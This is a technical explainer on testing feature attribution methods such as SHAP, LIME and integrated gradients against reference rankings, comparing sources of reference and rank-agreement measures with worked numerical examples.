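# Validating feature attribution methods against a reference ranking

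## What feature attributions are and what a reference ranking tests

A feature attribution method scores each input feature of a machine learning model by how much that feature contributed to the model's output. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence. Engineers use the scores to debug models, and people who act on a model's predictions use them to decide how much to trust the model.

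Different attribution methods often rank the same model's features differently, and for most models nobody has a list of correct scores to check them against. Testers can instead compare each method's ranking with a reference ranking, an ordering of the features that they trust for the purpose of the test. The conclusions they can draw depend on what the scores mean and where the reference comes from.

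*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a definition of attribution that fits most methods. A model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a number, such as the probability that an applicant will default. An attribution of f(x) assigns each feature xᵢ a number, which is its contribution relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline input holds an uninformative value for each feature, called its baseline value. For an image classifier, the natural choice is an all-black image. For other data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the all-zeros input and the population mean among the common choices.

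A local attribution concerns a single prediction, such as the rejection of one applicant. A global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a common way to get one is to average the absolute local scores over many inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) noted in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa.

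Attributing a model's output also differs from measuring what is in the data, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stress in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. If two columns carry the same information about default and the model uses only one of them, the other is informative in the data but irrelevant to the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) illustrates the difference with two similar procedures. Occlusion replaces a feature's value in the input of a trained model, so it explains that model's output. Leave-one-covariate-out deletes the column from the training data and trains a new model, so its scores measure how useful the column is for learning. A high leave-one-covariate-out score for a random forest therefore applies to random forests in general, and the particular forest a bank has deployed may behave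 differently.

So a reference ranking has to measure the same thing as the ranking under test. Otherwise the two can differ even when both are correct, as when a local ranking is compared with a global reference, or a ranking of what the model uses is compared with a reference about the data.

### How the methods produce scores

**Single-feature ablation** replaces one feature's value with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the change in output. The score of feature i is f(x) minus the output with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ. This method requires only the ability to run the model. Because it removes features one at a time, it can miss or double-count features that act together.

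**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, switches off random subsets of features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original, using the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ is a width the user must choose.

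**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, one starts with no features present, adds them one at a time in some order, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders. As a formula, with v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

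*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. With n features there are 2ⁿ such sets, so calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical as n grows. The paper's Kernel SHAP method estimates them with a weighted linear regression like LIME's, using weights chosen so that a regression over all 2ⁿ sets would return the exact values.

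**Gradient methods** use the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The slope at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise from the baseline of 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline input to the actual input and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has moved:

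φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the full difference in output between the input and the baseline.

These calculations can give different answers even when each is done correctly. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline and small changes in x₂ have no effect. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both features have been changed from the baseline to their actual values, and each is changed last in half of the orders. Single-feature ablation assigns 1 to each, because setting either to zero makes the output zero. Its scores therefore add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients ranks x₁ first, while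 the other two methods rank the features equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Even a single method can rank the features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are valid, because each measures the features' contributions relative to a different baseline.

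*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Comparing a method with a reference also compares these choices. If the two use different baselines, their agreement score may be low for that reason alone.

### From scores to a ranking

To turn scores into a ranking, one sorts the features from the highest score to the lowest. Sorting discards the sizes of the scores, which often aren't comparable across methods anyway. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. A LIME score is a coefficient of a fitted line, while SHAP scores are shares of an output. The interviewees instead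 compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise ranks database columns and ignores their absolute scores. It gives columns with equal scores their average rank, so two columns tied for second and third place would both have rank 2.5.

Before sorting features by attribution score, an evaluator has to decide whether to use signed scores or absolute values. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. With invented scores of 0.30 for sneezing, 0.15 for headache and −0.40 for no fatigue, "no fatigue" ranks last by signed score and first by absolute value.

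Ranking features by signed score suits the question of which features pushed the output up, but it can be badly misleading about which features mattered most. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, gives an example. Removing features in order of raw score changes the benchmark's measure a lot at first, then hardly at all, then a lot again when the strongly negative features are removed. The benchmark therefore ranks features by the absolute value of their scores.

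*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) also ranks SHAP scores by absolute value, for a reason specific to SHAP. The scores for one input add up to the difference between its output and the average output. If the output is below average, the sum is negative, and the features that explain the low output have the most negative scores. As an alternative, the paper mentions flipping all the signs whenever the sum is negative and then sorting. In the flu example the sum is +0.05, so no signs would flip and "no fatigue" would stay at the bottom.

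Sometimes the method determines whether to rank features by signed or absolute scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features inside a small language model, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity rather than part of the input. One of the scores it compares has no meaningful sign, so the comparison uses absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) computes the rank correlation between image attributions both with and without absolute values. The reference and the method need to use the same sign convention, or the test will count differences in convention as errors.

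### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

People who call an attribution "good" can mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two of them, faithfulness and plausibility, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. For attributions, this means how well the scores describe what the model uses. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for attributions means how well the scores match what people expect to matter.

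An attribution can look absurd and still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The ranking therefore probably described the classifier accurately, and a tester who marked it down for leaving out the religious words would have penalised LIME for a fault in the classifier.

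Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case, a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of benefit as a separate quality called utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. The hypothetical system has utility and some plausibility but no faithfulness.

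Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from it somewhere, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for the task.

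Agreement is a separate measure of how closely one ranking matches another, and it can be calculated without making any claim about the model. An overview of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists many studies that compare an attribution method with a trusted one, most often SHAP. It also notes the objection that two methods may share a bias, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

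A comparison with a reference ranking measures agreement, and what that agreement shows depends on where the reference came from. If the reference correctly describes what the model uses, agreement is evidence of faithfulness. If people drew up the reference from their own sense of what should matter, agreement is evidence of plausibility. If the reference is the output of another attribution method, agreement shows only that the two methods match, unless there is a separate reason to trust the other method. These conclusions are easy to confuse. Sarpong and Commey point out that an image attribution can match a human-drawn box around an object perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the model may be relying on something outside the box.

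### A running example

In this invented example, a model has six features, A to F, and a tester trusts a set of reference scores for them. Two attribution methods have produced scores for the same model. Each feature's rank is in brackets.

| Feature | Reference | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 (1) | 0.38 (1) | 0.42 (1) |
| B | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (3) | 0.27 (2) |
| C | 0.24 (3) | 0.26 (2) | 0.08 (4) |
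| D | 0.06 (4) | 0.06 (4) | 0.15 (3) |
| E | 0.03 (5) | 0.03 (5) | 0.05 (5) |
| F | 0.02 (6) | 0.02 (6) | 0.03 (6) |

Each column adds up to 1. All the scores are positive, so signed and absolute values give the same order. The reference order is A, B, C, D, E, F. Method 1 gives A, C, B, D, E, F. Method 2 gives A, B, D, C, E, F.

Each method swaps exactly one pair of neighbours in the reference ranking. Method 1 swaps B and C, whose reference scores differ by only 0.01. Method 2 puts D above C, although C's reference score is four times D's. A tester who checks only the top two features would find no error in Method 2, but would find that Method 1 gets the second place wrong. A tester who wants the three most important features would get the right three from Method 1 and one wrong feature from Method 2.

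To decide which method is better, the tester needs an agreement measure as well as the reference. An agreement measure is a formula that turns two rankings or two lists of scores into one number for how alike they are. Different reasonable measures rank these two methods in opposite orders.

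## Choosing the reference

Testers take reference rankings from five main sources: the weights of a model simple enough to read, features planted in synthetic data, a slower, more accurate calculation of the score that a method estimates, scores derived from logic, and human annotation. These sources reflect different meanings of "important", and each can mislead a tester in a different way.

### The weights of a transparent model

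A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone can read the weights, also called coefficients, so they look like a ready-made reference. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) used them as the reference for checking attribution methods.

OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark of attribution methods, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of eight datasets. It then ran six attribution methods and a baseline that assigns random scores on up to 1,000 test inputs per dataset. For the logistic regressions, it compared each method's scores with the model's coefficients. The neural networks have no such coefficients, so for them it used only tests that need no reference.

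One dataset, HELOC, contains 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, matched the coefficients perfectly on all six of the benchmark's agreement measures on this dataset. LIME came close. SHAP did little better than chance at finding the top features, with an overlap of 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.149 for random scores. Its rank correlation with the coefficients was 0.291, compared with 0.002 for random scores.

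The perfect scores follow from algebra, so SHAP's lower score does not by itself show that SHAP fails on one of the simplest models. The slope of a logistic regression's output with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, where p is the predicted probability and wᵢ is the coefficient. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so ranking features by slope gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient. For integrated gradients, Agarwal and colleagues switched off the multiplication by the feature's distance from its baseline value, which leaves only the average slope. A sixth method, Gradient × Input, multiplies the slope by the feature's value, and its overlap with the coefficients was 0.205, about the same as SHAP's.

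A small example shows why the reference should multiply each coefficient by the feature's deviation from its mean. Take the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ and an input where x₁ is 0.1 above its mean and x₂ is 3 above its mean. Ranking by coefficient puts x₁ first, but x₁ has raised the output by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while x₂ has raised it by 1 × 3 = 3. If the features are independent, these contributions are also the Shapley values, because adding feature i, with coefficient wᵢ, changes the expected output by wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) whichever features are already present, and averaging over all orders gives the same number. A method that calculates Shapley values correctly will then rank x₂ first, and a tester who uses the coefficients as the reference will mark it wrong.

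The coefficient is how much the output would change if the feature rose by one unit. The contribution is how much the feature has moved this output away from the average. The coefficient also depends on the unit, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its coefficient by 1,000 but leaves its contribution unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled the features, which deals with arbitrary units. But ranking the features by coefficient still gives the same order for every applicant, even though the contributions differ from one applicant to the next.

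The choice can reverse the verdict on two methods. Suppose that the model in the running example is linear, with these invented weights:

| Feature | Weight | Deviation from mean | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

So far the reference scores have been the contributions, and each method puts one pair of features in the wrong order relative to them. If the coefficients are the reference instead, the correct order becomes D, A, B, C, E, F, and Method 1 gets four pairs wrong while Method 2 gets only two. Method 2 looks better with this reference because of its real mistake, which was to score D too high.

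OpenXAI also includes a test without a reference, which adds a little random noise to the features a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On HELOC, the average change was 0.076 for the gradient rankings, 0.045 for SHAP's and 0.039 for random ones. Noise of the same size in every feature moves the output most where the slope is steepest, so this test also measures slopes and doesn't independently support the coefficients.

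Agreement with coefficients therefore shows that a method recovers the model's slopes. A tester who wants to check contributions can still use a linear model, but should first multiply each weight by the feature's deviation from its baseline value. Passing either test does not show that a method will work on a more complicated model.

### Features planted in synthetic data

A tester can also create synthetic data by choosing which features determine the label and generating examples. They then train a model on the examples and expect a good attribution method to rank the chosen features at the top. The tester knows for certain which features determine the label, but not which ones the trained model uses.

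Agarwal and colleagues describe how a reference ranking based on the features that determine the label can go wrong. Suppose the label depends on two features, and each is correlated with another feature that does not affect the label. The model may base its predictions on the other two features and still be very accurate. An attribution method that correctly ranks those two first will then fail the test.

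To avoid this, OpenXAI's data generator draws every feature independently. It produces points in well-separated clusters. For each cluster, it picks a random subset of features to determine the labels and gives each feature a random weight. Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that the most accurate model for such data must rely on the planted features in the planted order. The guarantee covers only the most accurate model, so it can't apply to the logistic regression, which reached 82% accuracy on the benchmark's synthetic dataset, compared with 90% for the neural network. The logistic regression has a single set of weights for all the clusters, while the planted features differ from cluster to cluster.

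A tester should therefore check the trained model before using the planted features as a reference. One simple check is to vary each unplanted feature and see whether the output changes.

A model written by hand can't have learned to use the wrong feature, because nobody trained it. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) uses such a model to rank job candidates. A candidate's score is the sum of their skills, experience and normalised grades. The model multiplies this score by 0.1 if the candidate lacks the job requirements and didn't attend a favoured university, and by 0.7 if they attended a disfavoured one.

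Heuss and colleagues could see the rules, but they still had to estimate how important each feature was. They expected the job requirements to matter most in an ordinary list of candidates, and hardly at all in a list where every candidate meets them. Expectations like these can expose a bad attribution, but they don't provide a complete ranking of the features.

**Suppressor variables** cause a different problem. A suppressor is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by helping the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose a model estimates how loud a voice is from two microphones. Microphone 1 picks up the voice plus a background hum, and microphone 2 picks up only the hum. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the voice is at 2 and the hum is at 3, the readings are 5 and 3, and the model correctly outputs 5 − 3 = 2. With a baseline of zero for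 both microphones, the contributions are +5 and −3.

Microphone 2 on its own carries no information about the voice. A tester who lists the features related to the target will list only microphone 1, and will count the −3 as an error. But the model does use microphone 2, and without it the output would be 5, so an attribution of zero would be unfaithful. Still, a doctor looking for signs of a disease could be badly misled by a high score for a measurement that has no connection with the disease, even if the score describes the model correctly.

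A suppressor must be correlated with another feature, so data with independent features contains none. But features in real data are often correlated, and a method's success on independent features doesn't show how it will treat suppressors.

Agreement with planted features is good evidence of faithfulness if the tester has confirmed that the model uses those features and no others. Otherwise, it shows that the method and the model together found the features that determine the label. In that case, disagreement could be due to either the method or the model.

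### A more accurate calculation of the same score

Many attribution methods estimate a quantity that would take too long to calculate exactly. A tester can spend far more computing time on the same quantity and use the result as the reference.

Heuss and colleagues tested their own method, RankingSHAP, in this way. It explains models that sort documents for a search query. Each feature's score is a Shapley value that measures how much the feature contributes to the similarity between the original list and the list the model produces when some features are masked. Their smaller dataset has 46 features and therefore 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) feature sets. For the reference, they used 2¹⁶ (65,536) random combinations of a feature set and a background example, which is a row of data that supplies values to replace the masked features. They chose this number by increasing the sample until repeated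 runs gave nearly the same scores.

RankingSHAP closely matched this reference. On the smaller dataset, it ranked the three most important features an average of 0.1 places from their reference positions, compared with 21.1 for random scores.

RankingSHAP and the reference estimate the same quantity, the reference with more samples. Their agreement shows that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well, but not that the quantity is the right notion of importance, because any fault in the definition affects both rankings equally. For example, Heuss and colleagues measured the similarity of two lists with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of documents keep their order, so a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top. Someone who reads only the first few results would want a different measure, and more sampling wouldn't reveal the problem. Heuss and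 colleagues do suggest a version that considers only pairs involving the top documents.

The comparison also penalizes methods that estimate something other than what the reference measures. One competing method averaged ordinary SHAP values over the top five documents. Those values may accurately explain why each document got a high score. Low agreement with the reference shows only that they don't explain the order of the list.

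Stable results between runs show that the sample is large enough to keep random variation small, but they don't make a sampled reference exact. Heuss and colleagues advise reading their own results with caution, because the exact values may be impossible to determine even with a lot of computation.

Exact Shapley values can sometimes be computed for small models. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared feature rankings from the SHAP software with rankings from exact Shapley values, for a class of models that includes binary decision trees, and found that the two almost never matched. A more accurate calculation is well suited to exposing this kind of failure. They also argued that the exact values are themselves misleading.

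### Scores derived from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva base their argument on a definition of importance from formal logic. For a given input and its prediction, a set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

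*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which relevance and Shapley values conflict. The model has two binary features, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

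To calculate the SHAP scores, assume that all four inputs are equally likely. The expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when x₁ is known, 5/4 when x₂ is known and 1 when both are known. The score of x₁ is the average of its effect when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

So the feature that determines the output on its own gets a score of zero, and the feature that can't affect the output while x₁ = 1 gets all the credit.

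Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but redefining v(S). Instead of the expected output, v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} and 0 for the other two sets, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also attributes SHAP's problems to the choice of v rather than to Shapley values themselves.

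The argument for these formal scores is that they come with guarantees. If a bank refuses a loan and a set of facts is sufficient for the refusal, no change to the rest of the application would have helped. Relevance also matches what it takes to change a prediction. In the example, the output stays at 1 unless x₁ changes. The conflict also appears beyond tiny tables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar problems in decision trees trained on public data, and Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous function with the same pattern of scores.

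Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on the discoveries made with it and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour. That seems right, since a widely used score could still be the wrong one for a given purpose.

A better defence is that the zero correctly explains how the output came to differ from the average. The output is 1 and the average is 3/4, a difference of 1/4. Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so these effects cancel. On this view, the zero means that x₁ had no net effect on the difference, not that the model ignores x₁. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it conflicts with formal relevance, so the example proves SHAP misleading only to someone who already accepts relevance as the meaning of importance. But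 they have a point that many people who see a zero next to a feature will conclude that it doesn't matter, which would be badly wrong here.

The exact zero also depends on how common the inputs are. If x₂ = 1 in only 30% of cases, while the features remain independent and x₁ remains evenly split, the scores become 0.10 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂. Neither score is now zero, but x₂ still ranks first, so most of the disagreement remains.

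When the output is a number, formal scores also depend on how large a change the tester counts as a different prediction. In the example above, any change counted. If changes of up to 0.5 don't count, fixing x₂ = 1 is sufficient on its own, because the output stays at either 1 or 3/2. This makes x₂, which was irrelevant before, as important as the other feature, and each gets a formal score of 1/2.

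Another weakness is that sufficiency is all or nothing. Two insufficient sets both count as 0, even if one comes much closer to guaranteeing the prediction. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), who favour the formal approach, point this out in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* and propose counting how many prediction-changing inputs each set rules out.

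Their example has three features, and any two of them are sufficient for the prediction, so the all-or-nothing score is 1/3 for each. Of the seven inputs that change the prediction, one requires changing features 1 and 2, four require changing 1 and 3, and two require changing 2 and 3. If the two features involved share the credit for each input equally, feature 3 gets 3, feature 1 gets 2.5 and feature 2 gets 1.5. The first score ties the three features while the second ranks them, so a tester who wants a formal reference still has to choose between the two scores.

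Computation time also limits the choice of reference, because checking whether a set of features is sufficient can take too long for complex models. In those cases, Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only those inputs.

Agreement with a formal reference shows that a method ranks features by their role in guaranteeing the prediction. SHAP's rankings usually agree poorly with formal ones. This is a reason not to read SHAP scores as guarantees, but it doesn't show that SHAP measures contributions badly.

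### Human annotation

People can also supply the reference by marking the words, pixels or columns that they think should decide the answer. This works for any model, even one whose workings nobody understands. But the annotators look at the input and the task, not the model, so agreement with their marks is evidence only that an attribution is plausible to people.

Annotations also tend to be coarse. An annotator who highlights three words in a sentence doesn't rank them, so the tester can check whether a method's top three words match, but not whether the method ranks them correctly. Annotators could rank the words, but their ranking would still reflect what people expect to matter.

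Some researchers suggest that domain experts should review SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues object that this is error-prone for complex models. A lending expert can judge whether ranking income first is reasonable, but this doesn't show whether the model relied most on income. Expert review is more useful for judging the model once there is other evidence that the attribution is faithful. If an attribution known to be faithful ranks postcode first, the expert's surprise is a reason to investigate the model.

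Human annotation is a suitable reference when the aim is to measure plausibility, for example when a company wants to know whether its explanations will make sense to customers.

### Importance in which sense, and for which use?

Before choosing a reference, a tester must decide what "important" means, which depends on who will use the ranking. With a bank's loan application model, an engineer who wants to know how sensitive the output is to small data errors needs slopes, and coefficients are a good reference for those. An applicant who asks why her predicted risk is higher than average needs contributions. If she asks which facts made the refusal certain, she needs sufficient sets. An economist who wants to know what predicts default in general needs a reference about the data, and may want suppressors left out.

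Even within one model, a feature's contribution to the scores can differ from its contribution to the order, as the job-candidate model of Heuss and colleagues shows. That model multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job requirements. In a list where every candidate meets them, this feature raises all the scores a great deal but doesn't affect their order. Ordinary SHAP gave the feature a high attribution, and RankingSHAP gave it one close to zero. Both were right, because SHAP explained the scores and RankingSHAP explained the order. A recruiter who wants to know why one candidate ranked above another needs an explanation of the order, so a tester choosing a method for that recruiter should use a reference about the order.

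## Measures of agreement at the top of the ranking

People who read attributions usually look at only the first few features, so many agreement measures exclude the rest of the ranking or give it little weight. These measures differ mainly in how much of the ranking they cover and whether the order of the top features matters.

In the formulas below, r₁, r₂, … are the features in the reference order, and s₁, s₂, … are the features in the method's order. In the running example, the reference order is A, B, C, D, E, F. Method 1 swaps B and C, and Method 2 swaps C and D.

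### Matching in order from the top

The strictest approach is to read both rankings from the top and stop at the first difference. The length of the common prefix is

L = the largest k for which r₁ = s₁, r₂ = s₂, …, rₖ = sₖ

with L = 0 if the first features differ. Method 1 has a common prefix of 1 and Method 2 has one of 2.

A tester usually has many instances, each with its own pair of rankings. The share of instances whose first k features match in order is

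P(k) = (number of instances with L ≥ k) / (number of instances)

The share P(k) never rises as k grows, because an instance whose first three features match also has matching first and second features. Adding up P(1), P(2) and so on gives the average prefix length. The separate shares are more informative than that average, because an average of 2 could mean that every instance matches in exactly the first two places, or that half of them match in the first four and the other half differ at the first.

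Both measures ignore everything below the first mismatch, so one early swap results in a low score even if the rest of the ranking is correct. Swapping only A and B gives a common prefix of 0, while swapping only E and F gives 4. The order A, F, E, D, C, B, which reverses everything after A, has a prefix of 1. Method 1 has the same score, although its only error is swapping B and C.

This severity can suit someone who works through the features in order, because a wrong feature in first place wastes their time. But the common prefix doesn't measure how much time is lost. Suppose an engineer looking for a bug spends a day on each feature, starting at the top. The engineer loses one day if the right feature is in second place and five if it is in sixth, but the common prefix is 0 in both cases.

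### Counting shared features

Krishna and colleagues defined four measures that compare the top k features of two attributions. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that the two top-k sets have in common:

FA(k) = |{r₁, …, rₖ} ∩ {s₁, …, sₖ}| / k

At k = 2, the reference set is {A, B}. Method 1 has {A, C} and scores 1/2, while Method 2 has {A, B} and scores 1. The order reverses at k = 3, where Method 1 has all three reference features and scores 1, but Method 2 has D in place of C and scores 2/3.

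Feature agreement ignores the order of the top k features, so at k = 3, C, B, A would score the same as A, B, C. It also ignores how far below the top k a missing feature ranks. Method 2 ranks C fourth, but its score at k = 3 would be the same if it ranked C last.

When k is large compared with the number of features n, even poor rankings get fairly high scores, because any two sets of k features share at least 2k − n of them. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two sets of five features share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

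**Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists:

RA(k) = (number of features in both top-k sets with the same rank in each) / k

At k = 3, Method 1 has only A in the same position as the reference, so it scores 1/3. Method 2 has both A and B in the same positions as the reference, so it scores 2/3. Unlike the common prefix, rank agreement still counts matches that come after a mismatch. At k = 4, Method 1 also matches the reference on D, so both methods score 1/2, and their scores remain equal for every larger k.

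A feature that is one place off adds nothing to rank agreement. If the reference ranking is A, B, C, D, E, F and a method's ranking is F, A, B, C, D, E, every feature is in the wrong place. Rank agreement is then 0 at every k, although feature agreement at k = 3 is still 2/3. Low rank agreement over a long list is therefore hard to interpret. For a news classifier trained on AG_News, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods may have chosen quite different words, or similar words in shifted positions. Feature agreement helps to separate the two cases, and it was 0.61 for plain gradients and Gradient × Input.

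The other two measures also account for the direction of each contribution. **Sign agreement** is feature agreement that counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both attributions, and **signed rank agreement** adds this condition to rank agreement. Both choose the top-k sets by absolute value. The scores in the running example are all positive, so the signed and unsigned versions give the same results. If Method 1 gave A a score of −0.38 instead of 0.38, the order by absolute value would not change, and feature agreement at k = 3 would still be 1. But sign agreement would be 2/3, and signed rank agreement would drop from 1/3 to 0, because A was the only feature with the same position in both rankings. A tester can add the same condition to the common prefix, which would also drop to 0.

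The signed versions suit explanations that tell people which facts counted for or against them. A bank that tells an applicant her savings hurt her application, when they helped, has made a serious error even if savings were the most important feature. However, the signed versions ignore the size of the disagreement, so scores of 0.001 and −0.001 count as opposites.

### Averaging over several depths

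Feature agreement can change sharply from one k to the next, so some measures combine several depths. Let A_d be feature agreement at depth d. **Average overlap** is its mean over the first k depths:

AO(k) = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ) / k

For k = 3, Method 1 scores (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 0.833 and Method 2 scores (1 + 1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.889. The formula compares only sets, but order now matters because a feature ranked too low is missing from the smaller sets. Swapping the features at ranks d and d + 1 lowers A_d by 1/d and doesn't change the values at other depths. Swapping B and C therefore lowers the sum by 1/2 before the division by k, and swapping C and D lowers it by 1/3. The reduction depends only on the ranks swapped, so swapping two almost equal features lowers the score as much as swapping two very different ones at the same ranks.

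A low average overlap can mislead because the measure depends on both which features the lists share and how they are ordered. Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, compared SHAP with TreeInterpreter, a faster method that follows only the path an input takes through each decision tree. The median score for the top three features was 0.61. They called the measure rank-biased overlap, but they probably calculated average overlap, because 0.61 equals (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, the average overlap of two lists that share only their first feature.

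They concluded that the methods shared only one of the top three features for more than half of the inputs, but that doesn't follow from the median. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B share all three features, yet their average overlap is (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 0.5, which is below 0.61. Some of the low scores could therefore come from methods ranking the same features in a different order.

**Rank-biased overlap**, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), replaces the plain average with weights that shrink with depth:

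RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that a hypothetical reader, who starts at the first feature, goes on to the next after each one. The reader stops at depth d with probability (1 − p)p^(d−1), so rank-biased overlap is the average overlap this reader would see. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 features for p = 0.9 and 2 for p = 0.5.

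The sum runs over infinitely many depths, while real rankings end. The usual remedy is to assume that the overlap at the last depth n continues for ever, which adds a term pⁿAₙ to the sum over the first n depths. In the running example both lists contain the same six features, so A₆ = 1 and the extrapolated scores at p = 0.9 are

Method 1: 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.955

Method 2: 1 − 0.1 × 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.973

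Without extrapolation, the scores would be 0.424 and 0.442, and even two identical rankings would score only 0.469. A tester therefore needs to know whether a software package extrapolates before interpreting its scores.

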